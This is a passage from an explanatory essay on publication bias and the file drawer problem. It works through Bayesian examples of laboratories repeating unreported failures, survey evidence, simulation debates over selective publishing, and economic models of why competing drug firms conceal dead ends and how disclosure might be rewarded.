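|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 9% | 63% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
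| 90% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

In the top right corner, most studies that found nothing do get published. If a study has ten independent tests and 70% of tests are null, only about 28 studies in 1,000 find nothing, so null-only papers would be rare even without much selection. The team's conclusion is safer for individual results, because in all nine cases a null result from such a study has less than a 10% chance of reaching an abstract. Tests within a paper tend to be correlated, which makes ten tests behave more like two or three, so the columns on the left are probably closer to the truth. But the file drawer contains whole studies, and the estimate for them is much less certain than the headline figure.

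About 5% of the abstracts in the sample report no statistical result, and the equations count them as unpublished studies. If all of them came from studies that found nothing, the chance of such a study being published would rise from 3.8% to about 15% under the team's main assumptions, which would still be a strong filter.

Briggs and colleagues say that the census can't show where the null results go. A political scientist who gets five null results might abandon the project, submit a paper and have it rejected, or rework the analysis until one of the five becomes significant. The abstracts would look the same in each case. Some of the null results may not be hidden, because researchers can report them in the body of a paper and leave them out of the abstract.

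In the early TESS experiments, many of them by political scientists, strong results were published about three times as often as null ones, which suggests that shelving whole studies can't explain a gap as wide as 26 to 1. TESS studies have unusually high power and motivated authors, which may explain some of the difference between the two ratios. Reworked analyses and selective abstracts could account for much of the rest, because they turn a study that would have been null into a paper with a positive result to report.

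How a null result was hidden affects anyone planning a similar study. If the result is in a table on page 20, a careful reader can find it. If the study was shelved, the reader finds nothing and may run it again. If the author reworked the analysis until the result was significant, the reader finds a positive result and has a reason to build on it.

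## How unreported failures lead others to repeat them

A researcher who doesn't know about an unreported null result has no reason to avoid repeating the experiment. How much work this wastes depends on how many other people have the same idea and how good the first experiment was.

### Ten laboratories and one wrong idea

Suppose ten laboratories consider the same idea, one after another. The idea is wrong, but nobody knows this, and each laboratory starts by giving it a 30% chance of being right. Their experiments have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A laboratory runs the experiment only if it thinks the idea has at least a 5% chance of being right.

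The first laboratory will probably get a null result. By the same arithmetic as in the example with 1,000 ideas, that result lowers the chance that the idea is right to 8.3%. After $n$ null results, the chance that the idea is right is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2^n}{0.3 \times 0.2^n + 0.7 \times 0.95^n}$$

which is 1.9% for two.

If the laboratories share their null results, there is a 90% chance that the first two experiments both find nothing and the other eight laboratories drop the idea. If one of the first two experiments gives a false positive, it takes four null results in total to bring the chance that the idea is true back below 5%. On average, the ten laboratories run about 2.3 experiments.

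If the laboratories hide their null results, each one starts from 30% and all ten run the experiment, which is nearly eight more experiments than they needed. The probability of at least one false positive also rises, to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and a laboratory will want to publish a false positive but not a null result.

A reader who sees only the paper with the positive result will estimate an 87% chance (24 out of 27.5) that the idea is right. Someone who could see all ten results, one positive and nine null, would estimate a chance below one in 100,000.

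Readers who know that journals filter out failures can correct for this only if they also know how many laboratories have tried the experiment. Suppose journals publish one success and no failures, and a reader starts out thinking an idea has a 30% chance of being right. If ten laboratories test the idea, at least one is almost certain to succeed if it is right, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will succeed if it is wrong. The published paper should therefore raise the reader's belief to only 52%. With 50 laboratories, the figure is 32%, so the paper provides almost no evidence. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a 2017 review of significance testing, describes a significant finding as "essentially uninterpretable" when null results on the same hypothesis stay unpublished, which is about right for a reader who has no idea how many laboratories are involved.

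### The same idea with weak experiments

In the next example, the laboratories have a power of 35% and everything else stays the same. That power is still higher than the 25% that Briggs and colleagues assumed for political science.

| Null results known | Chance the idea is right, 80% power | Chance the idea is right, 35% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 17% |
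| 3 | 0.4% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 2.0% |

Four weak null results provide as much information as one good one. Under the same 5% rule, the laboratories now need six null results in a row before they give up, and a single false positive along the way keeps all ten working. Even when they share all their results, they run about seven experiments on average, so sharing saves about three experiments instead of nearly eight.

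The probability of at least one false positive is still 40% if all ten run the experiment, because it depends on the significance threshold, not power. A lone positive result is less convincing, though, and should raise a reader's belief only to 75% instead of 87%.

A field that drops every idea after two null results will lose many correct ideas if its experiments are weak. Two good experiments would both miss a correct idea 4% of the time, but two weak ones would both miss it 42% of the time.

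### Which repeats are a waste

The example helps separate wasteful duplication from useful replication. An experiment's chance of making a real discovery is the probability that the idea is right multiplied by the power. At 80% power, this chance is 24% for the first laboratory and 6.6% after one null result. Most people who would run the experiment at 24% would decline at 6.6%, so a laboratory that runs it only because it hasn't heard about the null result is wasting its time. At 35% power, the chance falls from 10.5% to 7.9%, and a laboratory willing to run the experiment at 10.5% might reasonably run it at 7.9%.

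A repeat is also useful if it is much better than the original. If a laboratory with 80% power follows up one null result from a weak experiment, it starts with a 23% probability that the effect is real. That probability rises to 82% if the laboratory gets a significant result and falls to about 6% if it doesn't. Repeating a published success can be just as informative. A reader who is 87% confident in an effect after one positive result should be 99% confident if a second laboratory finds it again and 59% confident if it finds nothing.

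The calculation assumes the ten experiments are independent. If all ten laboratories use the same faulty reagent, the tenth null result adds very little evidence to the first, and an eleventh laboratory with a different method would be doing useful work. A technical failure in an unreported run is also no reason for others to avoid the experiment, though a warning about the problem would help the next team.

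Sharing saves no work if the laboratories all start at the same time, because nobody has a result to share yet. Nor does it help if only two laboratories ever have the idea, because the second would run the experiment anyway at 8.3%. The large savings come when many teams arrive at the same wrong idea over several years. This probably happens most often with ideas that look obvious, but how often is an empirical question.

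### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers repeat unreported failures. Franco and colleagues warned that researchers may be wasting effort on experiments that others have already run without success, but their data couldn't show whether anyone had. Rzhetsky and colleagues, whose work the science writer Philip Ball described in a column (Ball, 2016), studied the network of connections that scientists choose to investigate and found that researchers mostly keep working in well-explored areas. They similarly argued that science would be more efficient if researchers also published negative findings, so that others could avoid repeating the experiments. They reasonably inferred this from a model of how scientists choose problems, rather than from a count of repeated failures.

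Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, claims that every researcher has discovered, months or years into a project, that someone else had quietly abandoned the same approach. Lee offers no data for this and describes the paper as a conceptual framework, but does explain well why the repeats are hard to count. Researchers who repeat an unpublished failure have no paper to alert them, as they would if a rival had published a success first.

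Counting these repeated experiments directly would require a list of completed studies that includes the unreported ones, and a way to tell which of them tested the same idea. Someone would then have to ask the later teams whether they had known about the earlier result and whether knowing about it would have stopped them. Lists like TESS's meet only the first requirement.

The closest thing to direct evidence is Springer Nature's survey. Its authors asked how, if at all, respondents had ever used null results they had learned of from colleagues or from the literature. According to the table in *The benefits of sharing null results*, a web page from the survey, 27% had adapted planned research to avoid duplicating work that had produced null results and 13% had cancelled planned research for that reason. (These are the correct figures. The 22% and 11% given earlier come from misreading a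 chart in the white paper.)

These answers show that people change their plans when they hear about null results, as the ten-laboratory example assumes. But each respondent described a whole career, so the percentages can't be converted into a share of projects. Respondents could tick both answers, so the two groups overlap. The survey also measures only the duplication that people avoided, and the amount that happened may be larger or smaller.

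The survey also asked 1,228 authors what had happened after a journal published their null results, and 28% said that it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Most authors probably had no way of knowing this. Some do find out, like a Finnish engineer quoted in *The state of null results*, who heard from someone who had cancelled plans for a similar study. Others may have chosen that answer because they expect publication to prevent duplication.

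Two other respondents describe cases in which several teams had independently run into the same failure. A Canadian biologist told a journal informally about some null results and learned that other groups had found the same thing and had their papers rejected. The groups then submitted three papers together, and the biologist says their findings are now the mainstream view in that area. A Swiss biologist published a negative result and discovered that others had tried the same kind of experiment and failed too. Neither account shows whether the later teams would have stopped if they had known about the earlier failures. The Canadian account suggests that some of the repetition was useful, because several null results together persuaded people when a single one had not.

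One survey respondent, an American associate professor of medicine, claims to have lost more than two "critical research years" to a widely used method that didn't measure what it was supposed to, and to antibodies that were close to useless. This wasn't quite a file drawer case, because two journal articles had mentioned the problem briefly among other information, but the professor saw them only years later.

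Lee describes a 2025 study in which Toniato and colleagues trained language models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. The predictions were more accurate when the training data included failed reactions, which shows that failed reactions contain information that successful ones don't. Chemists who could see them would presumably choose better reactions to try, but the result concerns models' predictions, so it can't show how many chemists have run a reaction that had already failed in another laboratory.

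The cost estimates are the weakest evidence, although people quote them the most. Springer Nature cites the European Commission's *Cost Benefit analysis for FAIR research data* (2019) as the source of its €26 billion figure ("FAIR" stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). The study used seven indicators, including researchers' time, storage and licence costs, and potential economic growth. Only one, double funding, comes close to measuring duplication.

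The €26 billion total is also doubtful. The companion report, the European Commission's *Cost Benefit analysis for FAIR research data Policy Recommendations* (2019), puts the cost at €10.2 billion a year. Jean-Claude Burgelman, the official who commissioned the study, wrote in a mailing-list message, *Cost of Data Wrangling* (2020), that the Commission left out a further estimate of €17 billion for lost innovation because the data behind it were not robust enough. The two estimates add up to about €27 billion, so the total probably combines them. If so, well over half of it comes from an estimate the Commission didn't trust, and most of the rest is for things other than repeated failures.

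Two other figures have the same problem. The white paper cites a study that found more than $100 million a year of research waste at the US National Institutes of Health from unreported trials. That figure doesn't include the cost of any trials that repeated them. Lee cites an estimate by Iain Chalmers and Paul Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted. That waste has several causes, including researchers' failure to take account of earlier evidence, and the estimate doesn't separate out the effect of unreported null results.

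Good evidence shows that people change their plans when they learn of a null result, and there are believable accounts of several teams failing at the same thing. But no field has a reliable estimate of how often teams repeat each other's failures.

### The case for leaving null results in the drawer

Some researchers doubt that publishing everything would be an improvement. De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, simulated a field in which every experiment measures the same effect on 50 people. The true effect is 0.3 standard deviations. A result is published only if it differs significantly from the average of all results published so far, or from zero if none have been published. With 50 people, the difference must exceed 0.277 standard deviations.

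The simulation ran 5,000 times, and each run stopped at 40 publications. The average of the 40 published results typically missed the true effect by 0.0170 (the standard deviation across runs). When every result was published instead, the average of 40 papers typically missed by 0.0222, and it took 68 papers to match the accuracy of the 40 selectively published ones.

This works because the filter corrects errors. If the published average is too high, a low result is more likely than a high one to differ from it significantly, so the next paper will probably pull the average down. Early papers overshoot in one direction and then the other. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos had seen this pattern in real data and called it the *Proteus phenomenon*. In their example, the first published study greatly overestimated the link between a gene variant in mothers and neural tube defects in their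 children, and the second underestimated it.

De Winter and Happee think that a research community wants only a limited number of papers on one question, and that more papers burden editors and reviewers. If the number of papers is limited, a literature that reaches a given accuracy with 40 papers is better than one that needs 68.

But by De Winter and Happee's own count, those 40 papers came from an average of 704 experiments, and the other 664 went unpublished. If researchers had published all 704, the average would have missed the true value by only 0.0053.

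Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) center their reply, *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results*, on the time and money spent on experiments. A field that publishes selectively needs nearly 18 times as many experiments to produce the same number of papers as a field that publishes everything. Whether selective publishing helps depends on whether we count papers or experiments.

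The simulation's numbers show how far apart the two costs have to be. Let $e$ be the cost of running an experiment and $w$ the cost of writing, reviewing and reading a paper about it. Both fields reach the same accuracy, one with 68 experiments and 68 papers and the other with 704 experiments and 40 papers. Publishing everything is cheaper if

$$68e + 68w < 704e + 40w \quad\text{so}\quad w < 22.7e$$

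Selective publication is therefore worthwhile only if a paper takes more than about 23 times as much work as the experiment it describes. That ratio is implausible for a clinical trial or a year of laboratory work. It is more plausible for an online survey that takes a day to run and a month to write up, although a researcher could report such a result in a paragraph, which would make $w$ much smaller.

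Van Assen's team also tried a case closer to the ten laboratories, in which the true effect is zero. Researchers keep running experiments until the published studies together rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or more. If they publish everything, this takes an average of 3.84 experiments. With the filter, it takes 8.36 papers and 114 experiments. In this case the filter requires more of both, so no values of $e$ and $w$ would justify it. About 106 of the 114 experiments go unpublished, and most of them are wasteful duplication, since researchers who could see them would have stopped after about four.

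Their other objection is that a real reader has only one literature, whereas De Winter and Happee measured accuracy by comparing 5,000 simulated ones. The selective literature contains only results that disagreed with the consensus when they appeared, so they are widely scattered, and a standard meta-analysis treats the scatter as a sign that the effect really varies between studies. After 40 papers, the standard error is 0.051 in the selective literature and 0.023 in the open one. Van Assen and colleagues worry that researchers would then waste effort looking for reasons why the effect is large in some studies and small in others, when selective publication produced the differences.

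De Winter and Happee acknowledge major limits to their argument. Their filter compares each result with the current consensus, but they accept that in some fields a result may need only to differ from zero. When they simulated that rule, the average settled about 0.10 too high and stayed there. They also note that in some fields nobody replicates studies or pools the results, so a false first finding may go unchallenged. They conclude that the self-correction their argument relies on probably does not hold in many fields, and they do not encourage selective publication.

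### When a wrong idea becomes an accepted fact

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled whether a community ends up accepting a wrong idea. This is closer to the case of the ten laboratories than the simulations above, which are about estimating the size of an effect. In their model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. Readers update their beliefs after each published result, using the same arithmetic as in the example, and don't realize that null results are less likely to be published. The process stops when belief in the claim is high enough for everyone to treat it as fact (99.9% under the strict version of the rule) or low enough for everyone to drop it (0.1%).

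In this model, true claims are nearly always accepted, however few null results are published, but false claims are accepted too if null results are published rarely enough. With 60% power and the strict limits, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless null results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

Such a threshold follows from the ten-laboratory numbers. At 80% power, each published positive result multiplies the odds in favor of the idea by 16, and each published null result divides them by 4.75, so one positive result cancels out 1.78 null results. If the idea is wrong, 20 experiments will produce on average one positive result and 19 null ones. If all 20 are published, the null results far outweigh the positive one. But if fewer than 1.78 of the 19 null results (about 9%) are published, further research will, on average, make readers more confident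 in the wrong idea. At 35% power, a positive result cancels out about five null results, and the break-even point rises to 27%.

Real publication rates fall on both sides of these thresholds. Null results in the early TESS experiments were about a third as likely to be published as strong ones, which is above both thresholds. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 37 of the 38 positive studies were published as positive and only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative. Negative studies were therefore about 13% as likely as positive ones to be published as such, which is enough to correct the record at 80% power but not at 35%. Another five negative studies were published as positive, so more of the negative studies appeared in journals as successes than as failures.

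Nissen and colleagues found that demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't help when null results are very rarely published. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, stricter standards made no difference if null results had less than about a 10% chance of being published. This fits the break-even point of 9%, below which each new paper moves readers in the wrong direction on average, so requiring more papers doesn't correct them. With a false-positive rate of 25%, stricter standards made matters worse if null results had less than about a 30% chance of being published.

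P-hacking has a similar effect. If researchers report a false-positive rate of 5% but the true rate is 25%, a wrong claim can be accepted as fact even if every null result is published.

Nissen and colleagues limit their argument to minor facts that rest on a dozen or two studies, and exclude heavily tested ones such as the link between smoking and cancer. Their model also assumes that researchers keep testing a claim until they have settled it. Real researchers get bored, and Nissen and colleagues think many wrong claims are probably abandoned without anyone rejecting them. Another team can still pick up a claim that was dropped without a published refutation, so abandonment does little to prevent duplication.

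Nissen and colleagues also examined a model by Richard McElreath and Paul Smaldino in which selective publication can be an advantage under certain conditions, partly because it keeps large numbers of researchers from pursuing questions that others have already shown are probably dead ends. Publishing everything has a real drawback if negative results attract people to a topic instead of warning them off. But McElreath and Smaldino assumed that researchers judge a hypothesis only by its tally, the number of positive findings minus the number of negative ones. Nissen's team objected that a tally discards information. A single negative result gives a tally of minus one, and so do three positive results and four negative ones, but when false positives are rare the second record is strong evidence that the hypothesis is right. Hiding some results may help researchers who judge by the tally, but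 it does not help those who count positive and negative results separately.

### Which failures come to light

Ioannidis argued that null results become attractive to journals only after someone else has published a positive result on the same question. Nissen and colleagues give an example. When evolutionary ecologists first proposed that animals prefer symmetrical mates, the early papers all reported strong links between symmetry and mating success. Papers that found no link became more common as the idea became established. In Nissen's model, the community accepts far fewer wrong claims if null results become easier to publish as belief in a claim grows.

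Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, asked political science professors about hypothetical studies to look for three biases. The first was the ordinary file drawer bias against null results. The other two, which affect only replications, were a prejudice against repeating a study at all and a preference for replications that contradict the original, which they called "gotcha" bias. They found signs of all three, although the two replication biases were smaller than the bias against null results.

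Gotcha bias helps correct the record, but it does little to keep the ten laboratories from repeating each other's work. If the fourth laboratory publishes a false positive, the fifth has a better chance of publishing its null result because it contradicts a published finding. The first three had nothing to contradict, so their null results were the hardest to publish, even though publishing them could have kept the other laboratories from repeating the experiment.

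## Why competing teams conceal dead ends

The ten laboratories hid their null results because journals had little interest in them. A competing company that discovers an approach is hopeless has a different reason to hide it, because it benefits while its rivals spend time and money on that approach instead of on better options. It would keep the failure quiet even if journals wanted to publish it.

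*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) works out how two competing companies would handle their dead ends and what losses their secrecy would cause. Its main example is drug development, where companies often try similar compounds and drop them for similar reasons.

### Two firms and two lines of research

In the model, two firms start work on the same risky line of research. It may lead to a very valuable drug, or it may be a dead end, and the only way to find out is to do the research until it produces an outcome. A safe line will certainly lead to a much less valuable drug if someone works on it for long enough. The winner of each line takes the whole reward. A firm can work on only one line at a time and cannot return to a line it has left.

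Each firm can see only its rival's successes, because a firm has to patent a drug to make money from it. Neither firm can see which line of research its rival is working on, or whether the rival has hit a dead end.

Akcigit and Liu chose values that roughly match clinical trials from the late 1990s. They based the stronger firm on the top 3% of drug companies by research spending and the weaker firm on the next 3%.

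| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the risky line is good, at the start | 1 in 6 |
| Reward for the risky drug | $1.4 billion |
| Reward for the safe drug | $87 million |
| Average cost of reaching an outcome on either line | $63 million |
| Weaker firm's chance of reaching an outcome each month | 2.6% |
| Stronger firm's chance of reaching an outcome each month | 6.5% |

The stronger firm works 2.5 times as fast and spends 2.5 times as much each month, so an outcome costs the same on average whichever firm reaches it.

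If the firms shared everything and split the proceeds, both would work on the risky line until one got a result. That firm would announce it, and both would move to the safe line. Akcigit and Liu prove that dividing the two lines between the firms never does better.

Suppose the firms compete and the weaker one finds that the risky line is a dead end. It moves to the safe line, where the winner makes $24 million ($87 million less $63 million in research costs). If it tells its rival, the rival moves too. The weaker firm then has about a two-in-seven chance of winning, so its share of the safe line is worth about $6.6 million after allowing for interest. If it says nothing, it has the safe line to itself until the rival also discovers the dead end. In the model, this head start raises the value to about $11.1 million.

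The weaker firm therefore gains about $4.5 million by staying silent. Meanwhile, the stronger firm is spending $4.1 million a month on a drug that doesn't exist, and on average it will spend more than $40 million before it stops. Disclosing the dead end could save the stronger firm roughly ten times what the weaker firm gains by hiding it, but the weaker firm doesn't consider its rival's losses when deciding whether to disclose.

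### What a rival's silence reveals

Each firm knows the other would hide a dead end, so when it hears nothing, it suspects the other has found one. Bayes' rule gives how strong that suspicion should be, as in the table of 1,000 ideas.

Let $\mu_0$ be the chance at the start that the risky line is good, and $\lambda$ the monthly rate at which the rival reaches outcomes. Suppose $t$ months have passed without an announcement. If the line is good, the rival can't have reached an outcome yet, because it would have patented the drug. The probability of no announcement in $t$ months, given a good line, is therefore $e^{-\lambda t}$.

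If the line is a dead end, the rival may also have found nothing, again with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. But it may instead have found the dead end, moved secretly to the safe line and not yet succeeded there. That requires exactly one outcome in $t$ months, which has probability $\lambda t e^{-\lambda t}$. Silence is therefore more likely when the line is bad, and the firm's belief that the line is good falls to

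$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + (1-\mu_0)(1+\lambda t)e^{-\lambda t}} = \frac{\mu_0}{1+(1-\mu_0)\lambda t}$$

The model assumes that good lines and dead ends take equally long to identify, so the firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. If the firms shared their dead ends, a rival's silence would mean only that it was still working, and the firm's belief would stay at 1 in 6.

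| Months without news | Weaker firm's belief that the line is good | Stronger firm's belief that the line is good | If the line is a dead end, chance that the stronger firm already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 12 | 10.1% | 13.2% | 44% |
| 24 | 7.2% | 11.0% | 61% |
| 36 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 70% |

The weaker firm loses faith in the risky line sooner because its rival is faster, so the rival's silence is stronger evidence that the line will fail. After 36 months, the weaker firm's 5.6% chance of earning $1.4 billion from the risky line is worth about $79 million. Finishing that line first would also leave the firm a chance at the safe drug afterwards, worth about $8 million more. The total of $87 million equals the reward for the safe drug, so the weaker firm switches to the safe drug at that point.

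The stronger firm stays until it reaches an outcome. Its belief stops falling at month 36, because it knows the weaker firm will have switched by then whether or not it found anything. A 9.4% chance of $1.4 billion is worth more than the safe drug.

A patent can also reveal a dead end. If the weaker firm patents the safe drug in month 20, the stronger firm can infer that its rival found a dead end, because the rival would not otherwise have switched so early. The stronger firm would learn nothing from a patent in month 40.

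### What the secrecy costs

One of the two kinds of loss that secrecy causes in this model is the repeated dead end, in which one firm keeps pursuing a line of research after the other has found it hopeless. The firm that continues does so for an average of 9.6 months if it is the weaker firm and 11.4 months if it is the stronger one.

The other loss comes from abandoning a good line too early. The weaker firm reaches month 36 without any news in almost 12% of races, and the line it then abandons is good in about one in eighteen of those. The stronger firm is still working on that line, so the drug is only delayed. In the model, this loss is only somewhat less than $50,000 per race when the safe drug is worth up to $10 million more than it costs. That figure includes only the firms' profits, and patients would also lose from the delay.

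| Per successful risky drug | Dead ends hidden | Dead ends shared |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $499 million | $382 million |
| Time spent on risky lines, both firms added together | 14.9 years | 11 years |

One risky line in six is good, so each success takes six attempts on average. At $63 million each, six attempts cost $378 million, close to the simulated $382 million. Secrecy adds $117 million, nearly the cost of two more attempts, so the firms in effect pay twice for about two of the five dead ends that come before each success.

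Akcigit and Liu reduced the value of the safe line until the safe drug was worth only $1 more than it cost to develop, and the firms still hid their dead ends. The loss was $19.3 million per race, or 12% of what the race would have been worth with sharing, compared with 13% when the safe drug was worth $10 million more than its cost. If the safe line were worth nothing, neither firm would gain by keeping quiet and there would be no loss.

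The loss stays the same because it consists almost entirely of the rival's wasted spending, which doesn't depend on how much the secretive firm gains. The $1 case shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes that companies will let a rival waste tens of millions so that they can gain a few cents. A company that attached any value to its reputation or other scientists' good opinion would disclose its failures. Still, the result shows that an industry can lose a great deal from secrecy that hardly benefits anyone.

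These numbers come from the 2013 working paper. The published version, *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016, *Journal of the European Economic Association*), describes the same two losses in its abstract but gives no figures there, so the final estimates may differ.

### How much of this is evidence

None of these figures measures duplication. Akcigit and Liu assumed that firms conceal their dead ends, then chose values that made the model match published facts about the industry, including an average cost of about $480 million per drug. The $499 million is close to that average because they fitted the model to it, and only the $382 million is a prediction. A model in which companies share everything could also match the $480 million if an attempt cost $80 million instead of $63 million, so the calibration can't show which model is right.

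The working paper also claims that most of the cost of a new drug, which can exceed $1 billion, arises "because firms go through each other's early failed attempts". It cites the American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA. An earlier version, *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011), says only that most of the cost comes from failed attempts. It explains that companies screen 5,000 to 10,000 compounds, and test about 250 in animals and about five in humans. A company with no rivals would still pay for those failures. In the model, the share due to secrecy is only 23%.

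Akcigit and Liu also note that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell by more than 90% between the early 1960s and the early 2000s, and see this as a hint of severe duplication. Secrecy could explain at most a small part of the fall, because in their model ending it completely would yield about 31% more drugs per dollar, while reversing the fall would take about a fourteenfold increase.

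The model explains well why concealment happens. Concealment requires only that the firm can move to a safe line after the failure and that its rival wants the same line. If the rival would never compete for the safe line, the weaker firm would have no head start to protect.

### Why nobody buys a failure

If knowing about a dead end is worth over $40 million to one company and hiding it is worth $4.5 million to another, the two should be able to make a deal. The main obstacle is *Arrow's information paradox*, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

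A patent lets an inventor show a buyer everything about an invention and still forbid the buyer to use it. Companies that don't have a patent yet can reveal their information in stages. A small biotechnology company might show a large one its test results but not the structure of the compound, and sell the structure later.

The law and economics scholars Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki argue in *Rewarding Failure* that neither solution works for failures. A large company will keep negotiating over a promising compound because it wants the right to sell the drug. Nobody wants the right to sell a drug that doesn't work, so the buyer has no reason to keep negotiating after the first bad test result. Buyers and sellers would also struggle to find each other, since each keeps its current research secret.

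Even a signed contract would be hard to enforce. A company can use someone else's failure just by avoiding the same approach, which is harder for the owner to detect than a company making or selling the owner's invention. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a scientist who learns in one job that a potential Alzheimer's drug is toxic, moves to a competitor and argues there for testing a different drug without mentioning the toxic one. The old employer would have great difficulty proving that the knowledge played a part.

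American trade secret law covers failed research in principle, but a secret loses its protection once it is generally known in the industry. In an industry of ten companies, a court would probably withdraw protection by the time five of them knew, so the owner can't sell the same negative result to many buyers.

Patent law gives companies a further reason to conceal failures. An invention must be non-obvious to be patented, and courts treat other people's failed attempts as a sign of non-obviousness. A company that publishes its failure therefore makes it easier for a rival to patent the eventual success. Late in a race the effect can reverse, because if published failures have left only a few options, a court may decide that the remaining ones were "obvious to try" and refuse the patent. A company that has given up could then publish its dead ends to make a patent harder for its rivals to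 get, though this would also save them work.

Rivals may also distrust an announced dead end, because a company that says a line of research is hopeless may want it for itself. Akcigit and Liu consider a similar bluff in an appendix, where a firm starts on the safe line and hopes that an early patent there will persuade its rival that the risky line is a dead end. They find that this bluff is unprofitable if the risky line is valuable enough, but a false announcement would be cheaper than a patent.

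### Paying for dead ends

Akcigit and Liu propose getting around Arrow's paradox by having the firms commit to a price before there is anything to sell. Both firms pay deposits to a neutral mediator at the start of the race. When one of them reports and proves a dead end, the mediator publishes the finding and pays that firm out of its rival's deposit. Both firms then move to the safe line.

The payment for reporting a dead end must at least match the $4.5 million or so that a firm would gain by hiding it. It must also be large enough to stop a firm from working on the safe line in secret for a few months and then claiming the money. A firm that waits risks its rival reporting the dead end first, which would leave it paying instead of being paid. If the payments are large enough in both directions, that risk is not worth taking. Both firms must also prefer joining the scheme to staying out,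 and they must be free to leave at any time.

When the safe drug is worth only $1 more than it costs, the smallest payments that work are 50 cents for the weaker firm's report and 20 cents for the stronger firm's. The payments rise roughly in proportion to the value of the safe line, so the same equations give about $11 million and $4 million for the $24 million safe line in the main example. These payments are small compared with the waste they prevent, and they only move money from one firm to the other.

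Akcigit and Liu emphasize that they are not suggesting the scheme is practical. The mediator would need to know how fast each firm works and how much the safe line is worth, and be able to verify a dead end. The scheme also assumes that if one firm walks out, the other won't draw any conclusions, though a firm that suddenly leaves has probably just found something.

Guerra and colleagues worry instead that firms have little reason to go first when failures are public. In their model, a failed firm goes out of business, so it has no head start to protect and would sell its results at any price.

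Suppose there are ten possible approaches to a vaccine, only one of them works, and each firm tries one in turn. The first firm has a 10% chance of success. If it fails publicly, the second firm chooses from the remaining nine and has an 11% chance. But the second firm gets that chance only if the first fails, which is 90% likely, so its chance at the start is also 10%. The first firm gets no extra reward for showing the others which approach doesn't work.

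Secrecy restores the advantage of going first. If the second firm can't see the failure, it chooses from all ten approaches and may repeat the one that just failed, so its overall chance of success falls to 9%. This is the best argument for letting companies keep their failures secret, but Guerra and colleagues also calculate that secrecy produces the least investment in research of the four legal arrangements they compare.

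| Arrangement | Who can see the failure | Who pays the failed firm | Advantage in going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection or reward | Everyone | Nobody | None |
| Trade secret | Only the failed firm | Nobody | Yes, but firms repeat dead ends |
| Subsidy for publishing a failure | Everyone | Government or industry | Yes |
| "Negative patent" that the owner can sell | The buyer | The buyer, who can resell it | Depends on the seller's bargaining power |

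The subsidy works best in their model because it rewards the failed firm and informs all the others. It should equal the value of the failure to later firms. With ten approaches, five firms and a prize of $100 million, the first failure raises the chances of each of the four later firms by 1.1 percentage points, so the subsidy would be about $4.4 million. The subsidy for the fourth failure, which helps only one firm, would be about $2.4 million.

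Real governments would find these amounts very hard to work out. The value of a dead end depends on what other companies would have tried instead, which only those companies know. A firm could also claim the subsidy for work it had barely done, and officials might not be able to tell a genuine dead end from a project the firm had abandoned halfway.

Negative patents would let the market set the price, but they would bring back the problem of proving that someone had used a failure. They also suit firms that take turns better than firms that work at the same time, because a sale informs only one buyer while everyone else carries on. Guerra and colleagues suggest independent brokers who could examine a failure in confidence and tell a buyer whether it was worth buying. They prefer a mixture, in which the firm would own its negative result as a trade secret until the government bought it and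 published it. They leave open how the government would set the price.

The two models are more compatible than they look. A subsidy equal to what knowing about the failure is worth to other firms would usually be more than enough to persuade a surviving company to disclose it, since in Akcigit and Liu's example the rival wastes about ten times what the company gains by staying silent. The subsidy might not be enough in a race where there is little duplication to prevent and the company's fallback is very valuable.

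### Do academics hide dead ends on purpose?

University researchers compete as well, mostly for priority, the credit for being first. The explanation fits them less well than it fits drug companies.

The first difficulty is that an academic null result is rarely conclusive, whereas an outcome in the model settles the question. A null result from a weak experiment lowers the odds only a little, as in the ten-laboratory example. Announcing it would hardly discourage rivals, so a laboratory has little to gain by hiding it. Guerra and colleagues make a similar distinction, and their model gives an inconclusive result no value.

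Academics may also not compete for the same next project. Two drug companies that abandon a compound often turn to the same next candidate, but two psychologists who abandon a hypothesis will probably go back to separate projects, so neither gains from the other's delay. The model better fits laboratories in a small field where the next experiment is obvious to everyone, and companies that compete in a single technology, such as those that keep their AI safety work to themselves.

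The model also assumes that each firm knows who its rival is and how fast that rival works. A biologist may not know whether two other groups are testing the same idea or none, so she can infer much less from a lack of published results than a firm can from a known competitor's silence. There may be no results because nobody has tested the idea.

Researchers' own accounts suggest that they leave results unreported mostly through neglect. None of the 26 TESS researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result gave rivals as the reason. In the Springer Nature survey, far more people blamed the journals than their institution or funder. Researchers may be reluctant to admit that they wanted a competitor to waste a year, but having no prospect of publishing is reason enough to leave a result unreported.

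Guerra and colleagues think academics have better reasons than companies to reveal their failures, because a negative paper still counts as a publication and may lead to collaborations. That is true once a journal accepts the paper, and they acknowledge that academia has its own publication bias. Akcigit and Liu point out that some academic fields already reward dead ends, in the form of proofs that something is impossible. Such a proof is conclusive, unlike a null result from a small experiment.

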